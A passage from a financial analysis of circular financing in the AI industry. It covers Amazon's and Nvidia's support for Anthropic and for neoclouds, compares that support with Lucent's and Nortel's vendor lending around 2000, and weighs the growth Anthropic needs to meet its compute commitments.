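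The notes cover at most part of the rent. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's yearly commitment at about 39 percent of Broadcom's revenue, which was about $64 billion in its 2025 financial year. That makes the commitment about $25 billion a year. Anthropic has disclosed almost the same yearly amount for its own leased equipment, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. If those are the same lease, the notes could pay for about a third of it, and Anthropic would need cash for the rest.

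Anthropic may never use much of the credit line. Amazon held all the Anthropic notes that Cape Fear Advisors found outstanding at the end of September. Since then, Anthropic has raised $117.6 billion from its listing and the accompanying share sale. With that much cash, it has little reason to borrow at 9 percent. The line was probably more valuable in March, when Anthropic had less money and was about to order a lot of equipment.

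Outside lenders have also taken over some of the financing. Investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo have committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, which lowers the interest rate, while lenders take the risk on the other $4.5 billion without that support.

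Epoch AI regards the $4.5 billion as a sign that investors will lend against Anthropic's promise alone. That reading is fair, but the $4.5 billion is only 13 percent of the total. The other 87 percent shows that Broadcom can get cash from outsiders while keeping much of the risk that Anthropic won't pay.

### Nvidia's guarantees

A guarantee lets a chip maker help a customer without giving it any money. The customer borrows from a bank or an investment fund, and the chip maker promises to pay if the customer can't. Nvidia uses guarantees mainly to help developers who build data centres for AI labs and "neoclouds", younger cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out Nvidia chips in their data centres.

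International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reported from Nvidia's filing that the maximum Nvidia could owe under its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion in three months, to $118 billion. Of that, $105 billion relates to PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio that SoftBank's energy company is developing for OpenAI. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), and the Ohio guarantee takes effect gradually as construction proceeds.

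In exchange for that guarantee, OpenAI promised that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). That condition makes the guarantee a sales tool as well as financial help, and it prevents AMD from selling chips to the campus, whatever warrants AMD offers.

Nvidia can afford such promises because its chips are very profitable. Suppose a data centre company borrows $100 with Nvidia's guarantee and spends $60 of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia makes about $45 on the sale at the gross margin of about 75 percent it reported for its latest quarter. If the borrower defaults and the lender recovers $70, Nvidia pays the remaining $30 and is still about $15 ahead. If the lender recovers only $40, Nvidia pays $60 and loses about $15. This calculation assumes that the sale depended on the guarantee. If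 the customer would have bought the chips anyway, Nvidia took on the risk without gaining a sale.

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At that rate, it could pay the full $118 billion out of less than two quarters' profit. But borrowers are most likely to default when demand for AI computing falls, and Nvidia's own sales would fall at the same time, so its latest profit is a poor guide to what it could afford if lenders demanded payment.

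### Promises to rent unused capacity

Nvidia has also agreed to buy computing capacity from its own customers. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that, until April 2032, Nvidia would buy any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. In July 2026, Nvidia began offering to rent back unused capacity from other neoclouds at a fixed rate (Gioino, 2026, *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'*). Banks lend more readily to a data centre with some guaranteed income.

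If a neocloud has 100 machines and customers rent 70, Nvidia would pay for the other 30. It could use them for its own research, so it wouldn't lose the whole cost. Still, this is closer to what the critics describe than an ordinary loan guarantee is. In a slump, Nvidia would be paying to use machines it had already sold and counted as revenue, because no other customer would rent them.

Estimates of Nvidia's total exposure vary because they count different promises. An October headline in The Information, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, gave a figure well above the $118 billion in disclosed guarantees, so it presumably includes investments and promises to rent capacity. Gioino also reported that Nvidia may back up to $125 billion of a $500 billion financing platform with six institutional partners. Nearly all of that backing must be separate from the disclosed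 guarantees, because all but $13 billion of those are for the Ohio campus.

Some of the companies Nvidia helps have had trouble raising money on their own. In October, Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, a data centre company that had tried and failed to list its shares, according to *Huang* (Dina, 2026).

### Huang's eleven days away

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after a scandal over his private life that raised national security concerns. The scandal was unrelated to customer financing, but his departure quickly led people to argue about the policy because they associated it with him. Chief financial officer Colette Kress took over temporarily. According to reports that Technopolis News cited, she had resisted some of his deals and cut the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion.

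Joe Kaiser, an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that lenders might now decide an Nvidia guarantee was "not worth what it was worth a week ago". CoreWeave's shares fell about 9 percent that day and Nebius's fell 16 percent. Both falls are weak evidence for his view, because CoreWeave had risen 25 percent the day before and Nebius had just published a disappointing forecast.

Kaiser's argument is also stronger for future guarantees than for existing ones. A written guarantee binds Nvidia no matter who runs the company, and Nvidia was no less able to pay than before. A neocloud that expected Nvidia to back its next loan had more reason to worry.

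Five days later, Kress told analysts that Nvidia would keep helping customers with financing but would choose them carefully. She also said that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. She described this as a clarification of existing terms.

Baker went further than Kaiser, writing on 20 November that Nvidia had "to a large extent" funded purchases of its own chips, and that demand would drop sharply under a chief executive less willing to do so. Three days later, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*; Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*), only days after its chair had said the board "does not intend" to do so. The board said it was confident that Huang posed no national security risk (Dotson,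 2026, *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*). Huang's eleven-day absence was far too short to test Baker's prediction.

The size of Nvidia's sales counts against the stronger version of Baker's claim. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the latest quarter, a pace of about $463 billion a year. The full $118 billion of guarantees equals only about a quarter of a year's sales at that pace, and it relates to projects that will take years to build. Large cloud companies with their own cash and credit buy many of the chips. Baker's description fits some neoclouds much better than it fits Nvidia's business as a whole.

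### The $26.0 billion share sale beside Anthropic's listing

Seven suppliers bought Anthropic shares when the company went public in November 2026. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an investment arm of TSMC together paid $26.0 billion for 313 million nonvoting shares, at the public price of $83, according to Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised to invest under their 2025 deal. Micron makes memory chips, and TSMC manufactures the processors that most of the others design.

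For several of these companies, invested money has to pass through several other businesses before it returns as revenue. If TSMC puts $1 into Anthropic, Anthropic may pay a cloud company for computing, the cloud company may buy a chip from Nvidia, and Nvidia may pay TSMC to make it. Each company keeps part of the money for its own costs and profit, so only a fraction of the dollar could return to TSMC as sales.

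The $26.0 billion is also small beside the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, at 2.9 percent of the total. It is about 22 percent of what Anthropic raised from the listing and this sale together. Public investors paid the same price per share and supplied most of the money. At the early December price of $120, the seven buyers had a paper gain of about $11.6 billion, so the deal looks more like a good investment than a disguised discount.

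Amazon was the only major cloud supplier missing from the list. Neither company seems to have explained why, but the 12 percent cap is a plausible reason. Buying shares at $83 would have left Amazon less room under the cap to convert its old notes at about $3.37 a share.

### SpaceX, a supplier that doesn't appear to be an investor

SpaceX wasn't among the seven buyers either, and Zinner doesn't include it among the suppliers that finance Anthropic. There is no public sign that it owns a stake in Anthropic. Yet its subsidiary SpaceXAI has one of the largest contracts to supply Anthropic, for up to $120.5 billion of computing on Nvidia chips into 2029.

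Anthropic is committed to paying far less than the headline figure for that contract, because it can leave on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end, the last of them in March 2027. If it gave notice as early as possible, the contract would end by the end of June. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month from December, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion over those seven months, or 18 percent of the headline figure.

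A supplier can avoid circular financing and still take a large risk on one customer. SpaceX does not pay Anthropic to be its customer, but it depends on Anthropic far more than Amazon does. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the yearly value of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX equals 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue, while Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals 1.5 percent of Amazon's. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant for the machines, and it would have no Anthropic shares that might have gained value in the meantime.

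### Which form leaves the supplier with most risk?

For each dollar of support, a supplier takes the most risk when it buys the customer's shares, less when it lends to the customer, and less still when it guarantees a loan from another lender. Giving the customer its own shares carries the least risk for the supplier, although it can cost the most.

In the example below, a customer buys $100 of chips that cost $40 to make, and the supplier supports $30 of the purchase. If the customer succeeds, its shares double in value and it repays any loan with $10 of interest. If it fails, its shareholders get nothing and its lenders get half their money back. The supplier's own share price doesn't change.

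| How the supplier supports the purchase | Result if the customer succeeds | Result if the customer fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the customer's shares | +$90 | +$30 | $60 |
| Lends to the customer | +$70 | +$45 | $25 |
| Guarantees a bank's loan | +$60 | +$45 | $15 |
| Gives the customer its own shares | +$30 | +$30 | $0 |
| Doesn't support it | +$60 | +$60 | $0 |

A supplier that gives away its own shares in effect cuts its price by $30 and never gets that back. A supplier that buys its customer's shares, as Amazon did with Anthropic, risks the same $30 for the chance of a large gain. The lender and the guarantor are in similar positions, except that the guarantor keeps its cash unless the customer defaults. Nvidia's promise to rent unused capacity is harder to classify because it could cost Nvidia money even if no borrower defaults, but Nvidia would get computing in return.

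Ranking the deals by size changes the order considerably. AMD has no money at risk in OpenAI's warrants, while Nvidia has invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI's shares and committed up to $118 billion in guarantees. In terms of revenue in each company's last full financial year, Nvidia's guarantees equal about 55 percent and Broadcom's $42 billion credit line equals about 66 percent. If Broadcom's support for the $30 billion of outside debt is separate from that credit line, its possible exposure exceeds a year's revenue.

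Amazon uses the riskiest form of customer financing, but on a much smaller scale relative to its size. The $18 billion it has paid Anthropic and the $15 billion it may still have to pay together equal about 5 percent of its 2025 revenue.

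## What the deal says about an AI bubble

Amazon's April deal with Anthropic is weak evidence about whether there is an AI bubble, which depends on how much people and businesses will pay to use AI over the next few years. Anthropic's sales were running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. They would have to grow by roughly 50 percent a year until the end of 2030 for Anthropic to pay for the computing it has already ordered without using its savings. Amazon is spending more on buildings and equipment than its whole business brings in.

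### A bubble and a circular deal are different things

In a bubble, investors pay more for assets, or companies spend more on building them, than later cash flows will justify. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 on a data centre that lasts five years. If the data centre brings in $30 a year after running costs, that income is worth about $114 today to an investor who wants a 10 percent annual return. If it brings in $20 a year, the income is worth only about $76, and the company should not have built it.

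Neither figure changes if the cloud company owns shares in its customer, as long as the customer gets the $30 or $20 from its own sales. When a carmaker lends to buyers who repay their loans, the financing is circular but the market is healthy. People can also overpay for houses when the builders haven't lent them any money.

Circular financing can still make a bubble worse. It lets customers order things they couldn't otherwise afford, so suppliers build for demand that may not last. When that demand disappears, the supplier loses its customers' orders and the money it lent them at about the same time. This happened to telephone equipment makers after 2000, and critics of AI deals usually cite that precedent.

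### What happened to Lucent and Nortel

Lucent, which AT&T spun off in 1996, made equipment for telephone and internet networks. Some customers would buy only from a supplier that arranged their financing, and many were young companies trying to compete with the established phone companies. By September 2000, Lucent had promised customers $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, or 28 percent of that year's sales, according to Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002). The venture investor Tunguz (2025) calculates 24 percent because his sales figure includes businesses Lucent later gave up.

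Customers had used only $2.0 billion of that money by then, as Lucent's *Form 10-K* (2001) discloses. The trouble came over the next two years:

| Year to September | Sales | Financing promised at year end | Part that customers had used | Set aside for bad debts and customer financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $28.9 billion | $8.1 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2001 | $21.3 billion | $5.3 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
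| 2002 | $12.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion |

Lucent had planned to sell most of these loans to banks and other investors. It set up a trust to buy some of them, but after a credit downgrade in February 2001 it could no longer sell loans to the trust. By September 2002 the trust held about $350 million of loans to five borrowers, all in default. Lucent's own insurance company had taken on the risk of those loans, although an outside insurer covered losses above the first $90 million.

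The customers failed in this order:

- October 2000: NETtel files for bankruptcy. Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival, had given it $150 million of credit that year. In December the highest bid for all its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.
- January 2001: Globalstar defaults on about $800 million of loans from its suppliers Qualcomm and Loral. Euromoney called this the first hint of problems for many investors.
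- April 2001: Winstar files for bankruptcy. Lucent had promised it $2 billion and, by Tunguz's account, refused it a last $90 million. Lucent wrote off $700 million.
- May 2001: One.Tel, an Australian phone company that was using Lucent's money to build a mobile network, collapses.

Three projects, including those for Winstar and One.Tel, accounted for $1.3 billion of the $2.2 billion that Lucent set aside in 2001. Lucent told investors that it checked borrowers with a "disciplined credit evaluation". Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that the sales team had pushed the finance department aside and that nobody heeded warnings about customers' credit. It also reported that Lucent used $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000.

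Nortel's lending was smaller relative to its business. It had promised customers $4.1 billion at the end of 2000, about 15 percent of that year's $28 billion in sales. Sales fell to $17.5 billion in 2001, according to CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery*. Tech Monitor reported that Nortel set aside $767 million for unpaid bills and customer loans in one round of charges. Nortel's *Form 10-K* shows that by the end of 2002 the company expected to lose $824 million, or 74 percent, of the $1.12 billion that customers still owed on their loans. That percentage probably overstates the loss on Nortel's lending as a whole, because better borrowers were more likely to have already repaid their loans, which removed them from the total.

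The loans did less harm to Lucent than this history might suggest. Over two years, Lucent took charges of about $2.6 billion on customer financing, while its annual sales fell by $16.6 billion, about $2 billion of which was due to the sale of its optical fibre business. Lucent blamed the drop mainly on spending cuts by large phone companies, and said the weak finances of some customers had mattered much less. The five largest customers of its fixed-line network division accounted for about 45 percent of that division's fall in sales in 2002.

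Start-ups that had borrowed money failed first, but spending cuts by established companies did more damage. If that pattern repeats, a general fall in spending on AI computing is a bigger risk to Amazon than losing the money it put into Anthropic. Trouble would probably appear at small data centre companies that depend on Nvidia's guarantees before it appeared at Anthropic.

Lucent also had an accounting scandal, separate from its lending. Tunguz notes that the SEC charged it with improperly recording $1.148 billion of revenue in 2000, including $452 million of equipment that distributors had not yet sold. Secret side agreements let some distributors return goods. There is no evidence of anything similar between Amazon and Anthropic.

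### Amazon next to Lucent

Amazon has paid $18 billion to Anthropic and may have to pay another $15 billion. Comparing this with all of Amazon's sales makes it look tiny, but groceries and parcels have little to do with the matter. AWS is the better comparison:

| | Lucent, September 2000 | Amazon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of support | Loans and guarantees | Shares and convertible notes |
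| Total promised | $8.1 billion to all customers | $33 billion to Anthropic, up to $83 billion with OpenAI |
| Promised money ÷ yearly sales | 28% | 18% of AWS sales, 45% with OpenAI |
| Cash from operations over the year | −$0.7 billion | +$168.3 billion |
| State of the financed customers | Many young companies with weak credit | Anthropic sells $17.0 billion a quarter and roughly breaks even on operations |
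| Capacity | Too much by 2002 | Short |

Amazon has promised more support than Lucent did if its support for OpenAI is included, and that part of the comparison favours the critics. Most of Amazon's new money buys shares, which are riskier per dollar than Lucent's loans were but can gain far more.

Unlike Lucent, Amazon can afford to lose the money. If Amazon paid the full $83 billion and both labs failed, the loss would equal about half of one year's cash from operations. Lucent reported a profit of $1.4 billion from continuing operations in 2000, but those operations used $703 million in cash. Anyone who compared the two numbers would have seen a warning before any large customer failed. Anthropic is in the opposite position, with a huge reported loss but positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

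Lucent's two largest customers, AT&T and Verizon, supplied 23 percent of its revenue, and both were established companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, both young companies, account for about 43 percent of the AWS backlog, so AWS depends more on them for future sales than Lucent depended on AT&T and Verizon for current sales.

Network capacity in 2000 is hard to compare with cloud capacity in 2025. Tunguz writes that fibre networks were using less than 0.002 percent of their capacity in 2000, whereas Microsoft and AWS reported shortages in 2025. He also writes that the fibre could become 60,000 times faster. One divided by 60,000 is about 0.0017 percent, so he seems to be measuring the old networks against what the fibre could carry with much better equipment. The real glut was smaller, though Lucent did list "network overcapacity" among the causes of its fall.

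Compute is scarce at present. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long contracts, which it would not have done if cheaper capacity were easy to find. But most of its compute bill goes on research and training, which pay off only if people buy later models. The shortage therefore depends partly on the AI labs' confidence in future sales, which they could lose quickly.

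### What the sales figures show

Anthropic's customers have increased their spending much faster than most people expected at the start of 2026. The company gave the first three run-rate revenue figures below. The fourth comes from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, published before the prospectus, and the last is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Date | Sales per year at that pace |
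|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
| April 2026 | Over $30 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| Before the October prospectus | $65 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $68 billion |

Kahn reported that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Most can leave at short notice, which makes the revenue less secure but better evidence of demand. Customers who keep paying when they could leave presumably still want the product, whereas a customer on a three-year contract may be paying for something it regrets.

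Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter sales growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. But one quarter is limited evidence, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so it may have had more demand than it could serve.

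Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that only one of its last seven quarters, the second of 2026, had an operating profit. The third-quarter loss of $567 million included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion that quarter. The business roughly breaks even while growing very fast, which puts it in a far better position than the carriers that Lucent financed, but it has yet to earn a steady profit.

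### Prices, and whether customers profit

Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue, or 5 percent of its second-quarter sales, between the second and third quarters through price cuts on new models and discounts to customers. Higher use added roughly ten times as much revenue, so price cuts have done little damage so far.

A price war could do far more damage. At first-half rates, for every $100 of revenue, Anthropic spends $15 on computing to serve customers and $40 on other computing. If prices halved and customers used Claude no more, revenue would fall to $50 while the compute bill stayed at $55. If customers used Claude twice as much at the lower prices, revenue would return to $100 but the bill would rise to $70. Anthropic would then have to run its models more cheaply or do less research.

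Prices at Amazon also show some sign of falling. Amazon reported that the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) on Bedrock grew nearly seventeenfold in a year. Spending there by the 500 largest US companies grew nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, and customers may have shifted to cheaper models, but the gap suggests that the average token now costs much less.

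Nobody has shown convincingly that customers make money from the AI they buy. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Forty percent of the companies had cut costs by less than 10 percent with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", and an early investor in Anthropic told Axios that the risk was worth watching.

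The survey is less damning than Bain's phrase. An 8 percent saving can be worth a lot to a large company, and cost savings don't include any new sales. Companies also kept spending, and Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the quarter after the survey appeared. But businesses can spend for a year or two before anyone checks the results, because their rivals are spending or the chief executive wants an AI project. Some of Anthropic's customers are themselves AI start-ups, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and can pay with investors' money. Sales to them look the same in Anthropic's accounts as sales to a bank that saves money with Claude.

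### How much growth is enough?

Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to compute and infrastructure, MarketWatch reports that $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030. If Anthropic keeps spending 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as it did in the first half of 2026, it needs about $814 billion of revenue between October 2026 and then. The table starts from the third-quarter pace and assumes steady growth:

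| Sales growth per year | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | 55 percent of that revenue | Shortfall against $447.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $288 billion | $159 billion | $289 billion |
| 25% | $494 billion | $272 billion | $176 billion |
| 50% | $810 billion | $445 billion | $2 billion |

Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its listing and the accompanying private placement raised another $117.6 billion in November, for a total of about $250 billion. It could cover the shortfall at 25 percent growth, though little would remain for the $447.9 billion due after 2030. With no growth, it would run out of money before the end of the decade. The table leaves out any computing that Anthropic has yet to order, and fast growth would require more computing.

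Growth of 50 percent a year would be a sharp slowdown for a company whose sales rose more than elevenfold over the past year, but few companies have sustained that rate for four years from a base this large. Anthropic projects faster growth. Morningstar describes the $65 billion pace as a third of the company's projection for 2028, which implies about $195 billion. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it cannot assure investors its revenue "will continue to grow at all".

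To justify its share price, Anthropic would have to grow at a similar pace for longer. At $120 a share in early December, the stock market valued the company at about $2.2 trillion. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year for five years, Anthropic would have to be worth $3.5 trillion at the end of that period. If they are then willing to pay 25 times its yearly profit, it would have to earn $140 billion a year. If it kept 25 percent of its revenue as profit, it would need sales of about $560 billion, so it would have to grow just over 50 percent a year until 2031.

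At 25 percent growth, Anthropic could pay Amazon until the end of 2030 and its shareholders could still lose most of their money. A crash in AI shares therefore wouldn't prove that the cloud contracts were bad, and the shares might not have been worth $120 even if Anthropic paid its bills for a decade.

The recent enthusiasm for those shares is better evidence of investors' mood than of cash flows. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Two and a half weeks later, the shares traded 62 percent above the middle of that range. Stan reported that they rose on their first day while US share indexes fell to seven-month lows. According to CBS News, the listing also broke the record SpaceX set in June, when it raised $75 billion. Record share sales often come late in a boom, but they also happen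 when companies have become much larger.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thinks the compute bill is a modest threat to Anthropic's value. He told clients that his estimate of that value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion, or about 11 percent, if Anthropic spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue didn't keep up. PitchBook had earlier estimated a fall of at least 70 percent if Anthropic's gross margin collapsed. By these estimates, prices are a bigger risk to investors than the size of the commitments. An 11 percent fall seems too small to me for a company that couldn't sell the computing it had ordered.

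### Amazon's cash and Jassy's case

Amazon generated $168.3 billion of cash from its operations in the year to September 2026, up 29 percent from a year earlier. It spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, up 82 percent. That left free cash flow of negative $42.4 billion, compared with positive $14.8 billion a year earlier.

Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. In February, it planned to spend $200 billion. Chief executive Andy Jassy attributed most of the $20 billion increase to higher memory chip prices, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Much of that $20 billion will therefore probably buy no extra computing capacity. The $220 billion also covers robots and satellites.

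If cash from operations grew by another 29 percent, it would reach about $217 billion and almost match this year's budget. But Amazon plans to spend significantly more in 2027, so it will probably need to borrow or use savings again. Concern about this helped push Amazon's shares down after the October results. D'Innocenzio noted that Alphabet's shares had fallen earlier that day, after it also reported using up more cash.

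Amazon is still in a very different position from Lucent, whose everyday business consumed cash. Amazon's business produces a great deal of cash, but the company chooses to spend more than it produces. It could bring its cash flow back above zero fairly soon by building less. However, the amount it can cut is limited because it has promised capacity to Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and would lose their payments if it failed to deliver.

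Jassy argues that customers are waiting for the capacity. Over the summer he told investors that even $220 billion would not meet all of this year's demand. In October he said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year, and that "customers are gobbling it up". He expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to pass $1 trillion in yearly sales within five to ten years.

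The latest results support him. AWS grew faster than at any time in nearly five years, and its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Its profit margin rose from about 35 to 39 percent, although one might expect the cost of all the new equipment to lower it. Some of that cost is not yet in the accounts, because a company starts depreciating a data centre only when it is ready for use.

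The trillion-dollar forecast is much bolder. AWS would need to grow by about 40 percent a year to reach it in five years, or 18 percent a year to reach it in ten. The ten-year pace looks possible for a business that has just grown by 39 percent, but the five-year pace would require AWS to sustain a growth rate it has only just reached.

A lot depends on how long the equipment lasts. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of a server's life from six years to five. Tunguz cites estimates that AI chips in busy data centres last only one to three years, although companies' experience varies. The table spreads this year's $220 billion over different lifetimes and compares the yearly cost with the $74 billion of extra sales that AWS would gain by growing 40 percent:

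| Life of the equipment | Yearly cost of $220 billion | What remains of $74 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $37 billion | $37 billion |
| 5 years | $44 billion | $30 billion |
| 3 years | $73 billion | Under $1 billion |

The amounts in the last column would also have to cover electricity and staff. The comparison makes Amazon look worse than it should, because buildings last for decades and some of the money goes to its retail business. But it shows why a short pause in demand would do more damage than it did in telecoms. An AI chip loses much of its value if it sits unused for three years, while optical fibre can lie in the ground for ten years and still carry data.

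### What would prove each side wrong?

Ed Zitron and Dean Baker think money from suppliers and investors supports much of the demand for AI computing, while Jassy and Amodei think customers support it or soon will. Only Jassy has given a forecast precise enough to check directly, so the other tests below are inferences from each person's argument.

| Who | What he argues | What would count against it |
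|---|---|---|
| Zitron | AI labs can't pay their compute bills without constant new money | Anthropic pays the $69.8 billion due by September 2027 mainly from its sales |
| Baker | Purchases would drop sharply if suppliers stopped funding them | Suppliers cut their funding and chip sales hold up |
| Jassy | AWS will grow by over 40 percent in 2027 and 2028 | AWS sales are well below $64 billion in the third quarter of 2027 |
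| Amodei | The revenue will arrive in time to pay for the data centres | Sales growth falls far below 50 percent and Anthropic lives on its savings |

Zitron's test will come first. At the third-quarter pace, 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue would pay for about $37 billion of compute in a year, a little over half of what falls due. Covering all of it with the same share would take $127 billion in sales over the twelve months. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, is between the two camps. He credits Anthropic with "efficient use of capital" so far, but expects the coming quarters to test that efficiency as the company takes direct control of its computing.

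Baker's claim is the hardest to check because suppliers are most likely to stop funding their customers when demand is already weak. If funding and demand fell together, nobody could easily tell which had caused the other to fall.

Tunguz, writing in 2025, accepted that Nvidia's deals looked like Lucent's but concluded that this time the merry-go-round "has paying riders". His figure for Nvidia included the abandoned $100 billion plan for OpenAI, so he overstated that part of the danger. He said he would watch for idle chips, defaults on debt secured by chips, and a failure to find new customers. These are sensible warning signs, and idle chips would be the most useful because they would appear before anyone missed a payment.

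Official warnings about AI valuations began before the April deal. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and that share prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI. It worried that power shortages could hold the industry back, or that a technical breakthrough could reduce the need for data centres. The warning would look mistaken only if AI companies' profits grew enough to justify the prices. A year of rising prices doesn't refute it, because it was a warning about risk.

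The same month, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, compared the AI boom to the dot-com years. He thought a crash was less likely to spread through the financial system because companies were not paying for the boom with debt, and shareholders would take most of the losses.

His reason for calm has weakened since then. Amazon raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, and Apollo's investors are lending against Anthropic's rent. Some borrowing is also hard to see. The economist Paul Kedrosky, whom Tunguz quotes, describes how a technology company and an investment firm set up a separate company to build a data centre, usually borrowing 70 to 90 percent of the money. The technology company rents and controls the building, but the debt stays out of its accounts. If it stopped paying rent, the lenders could lose money.
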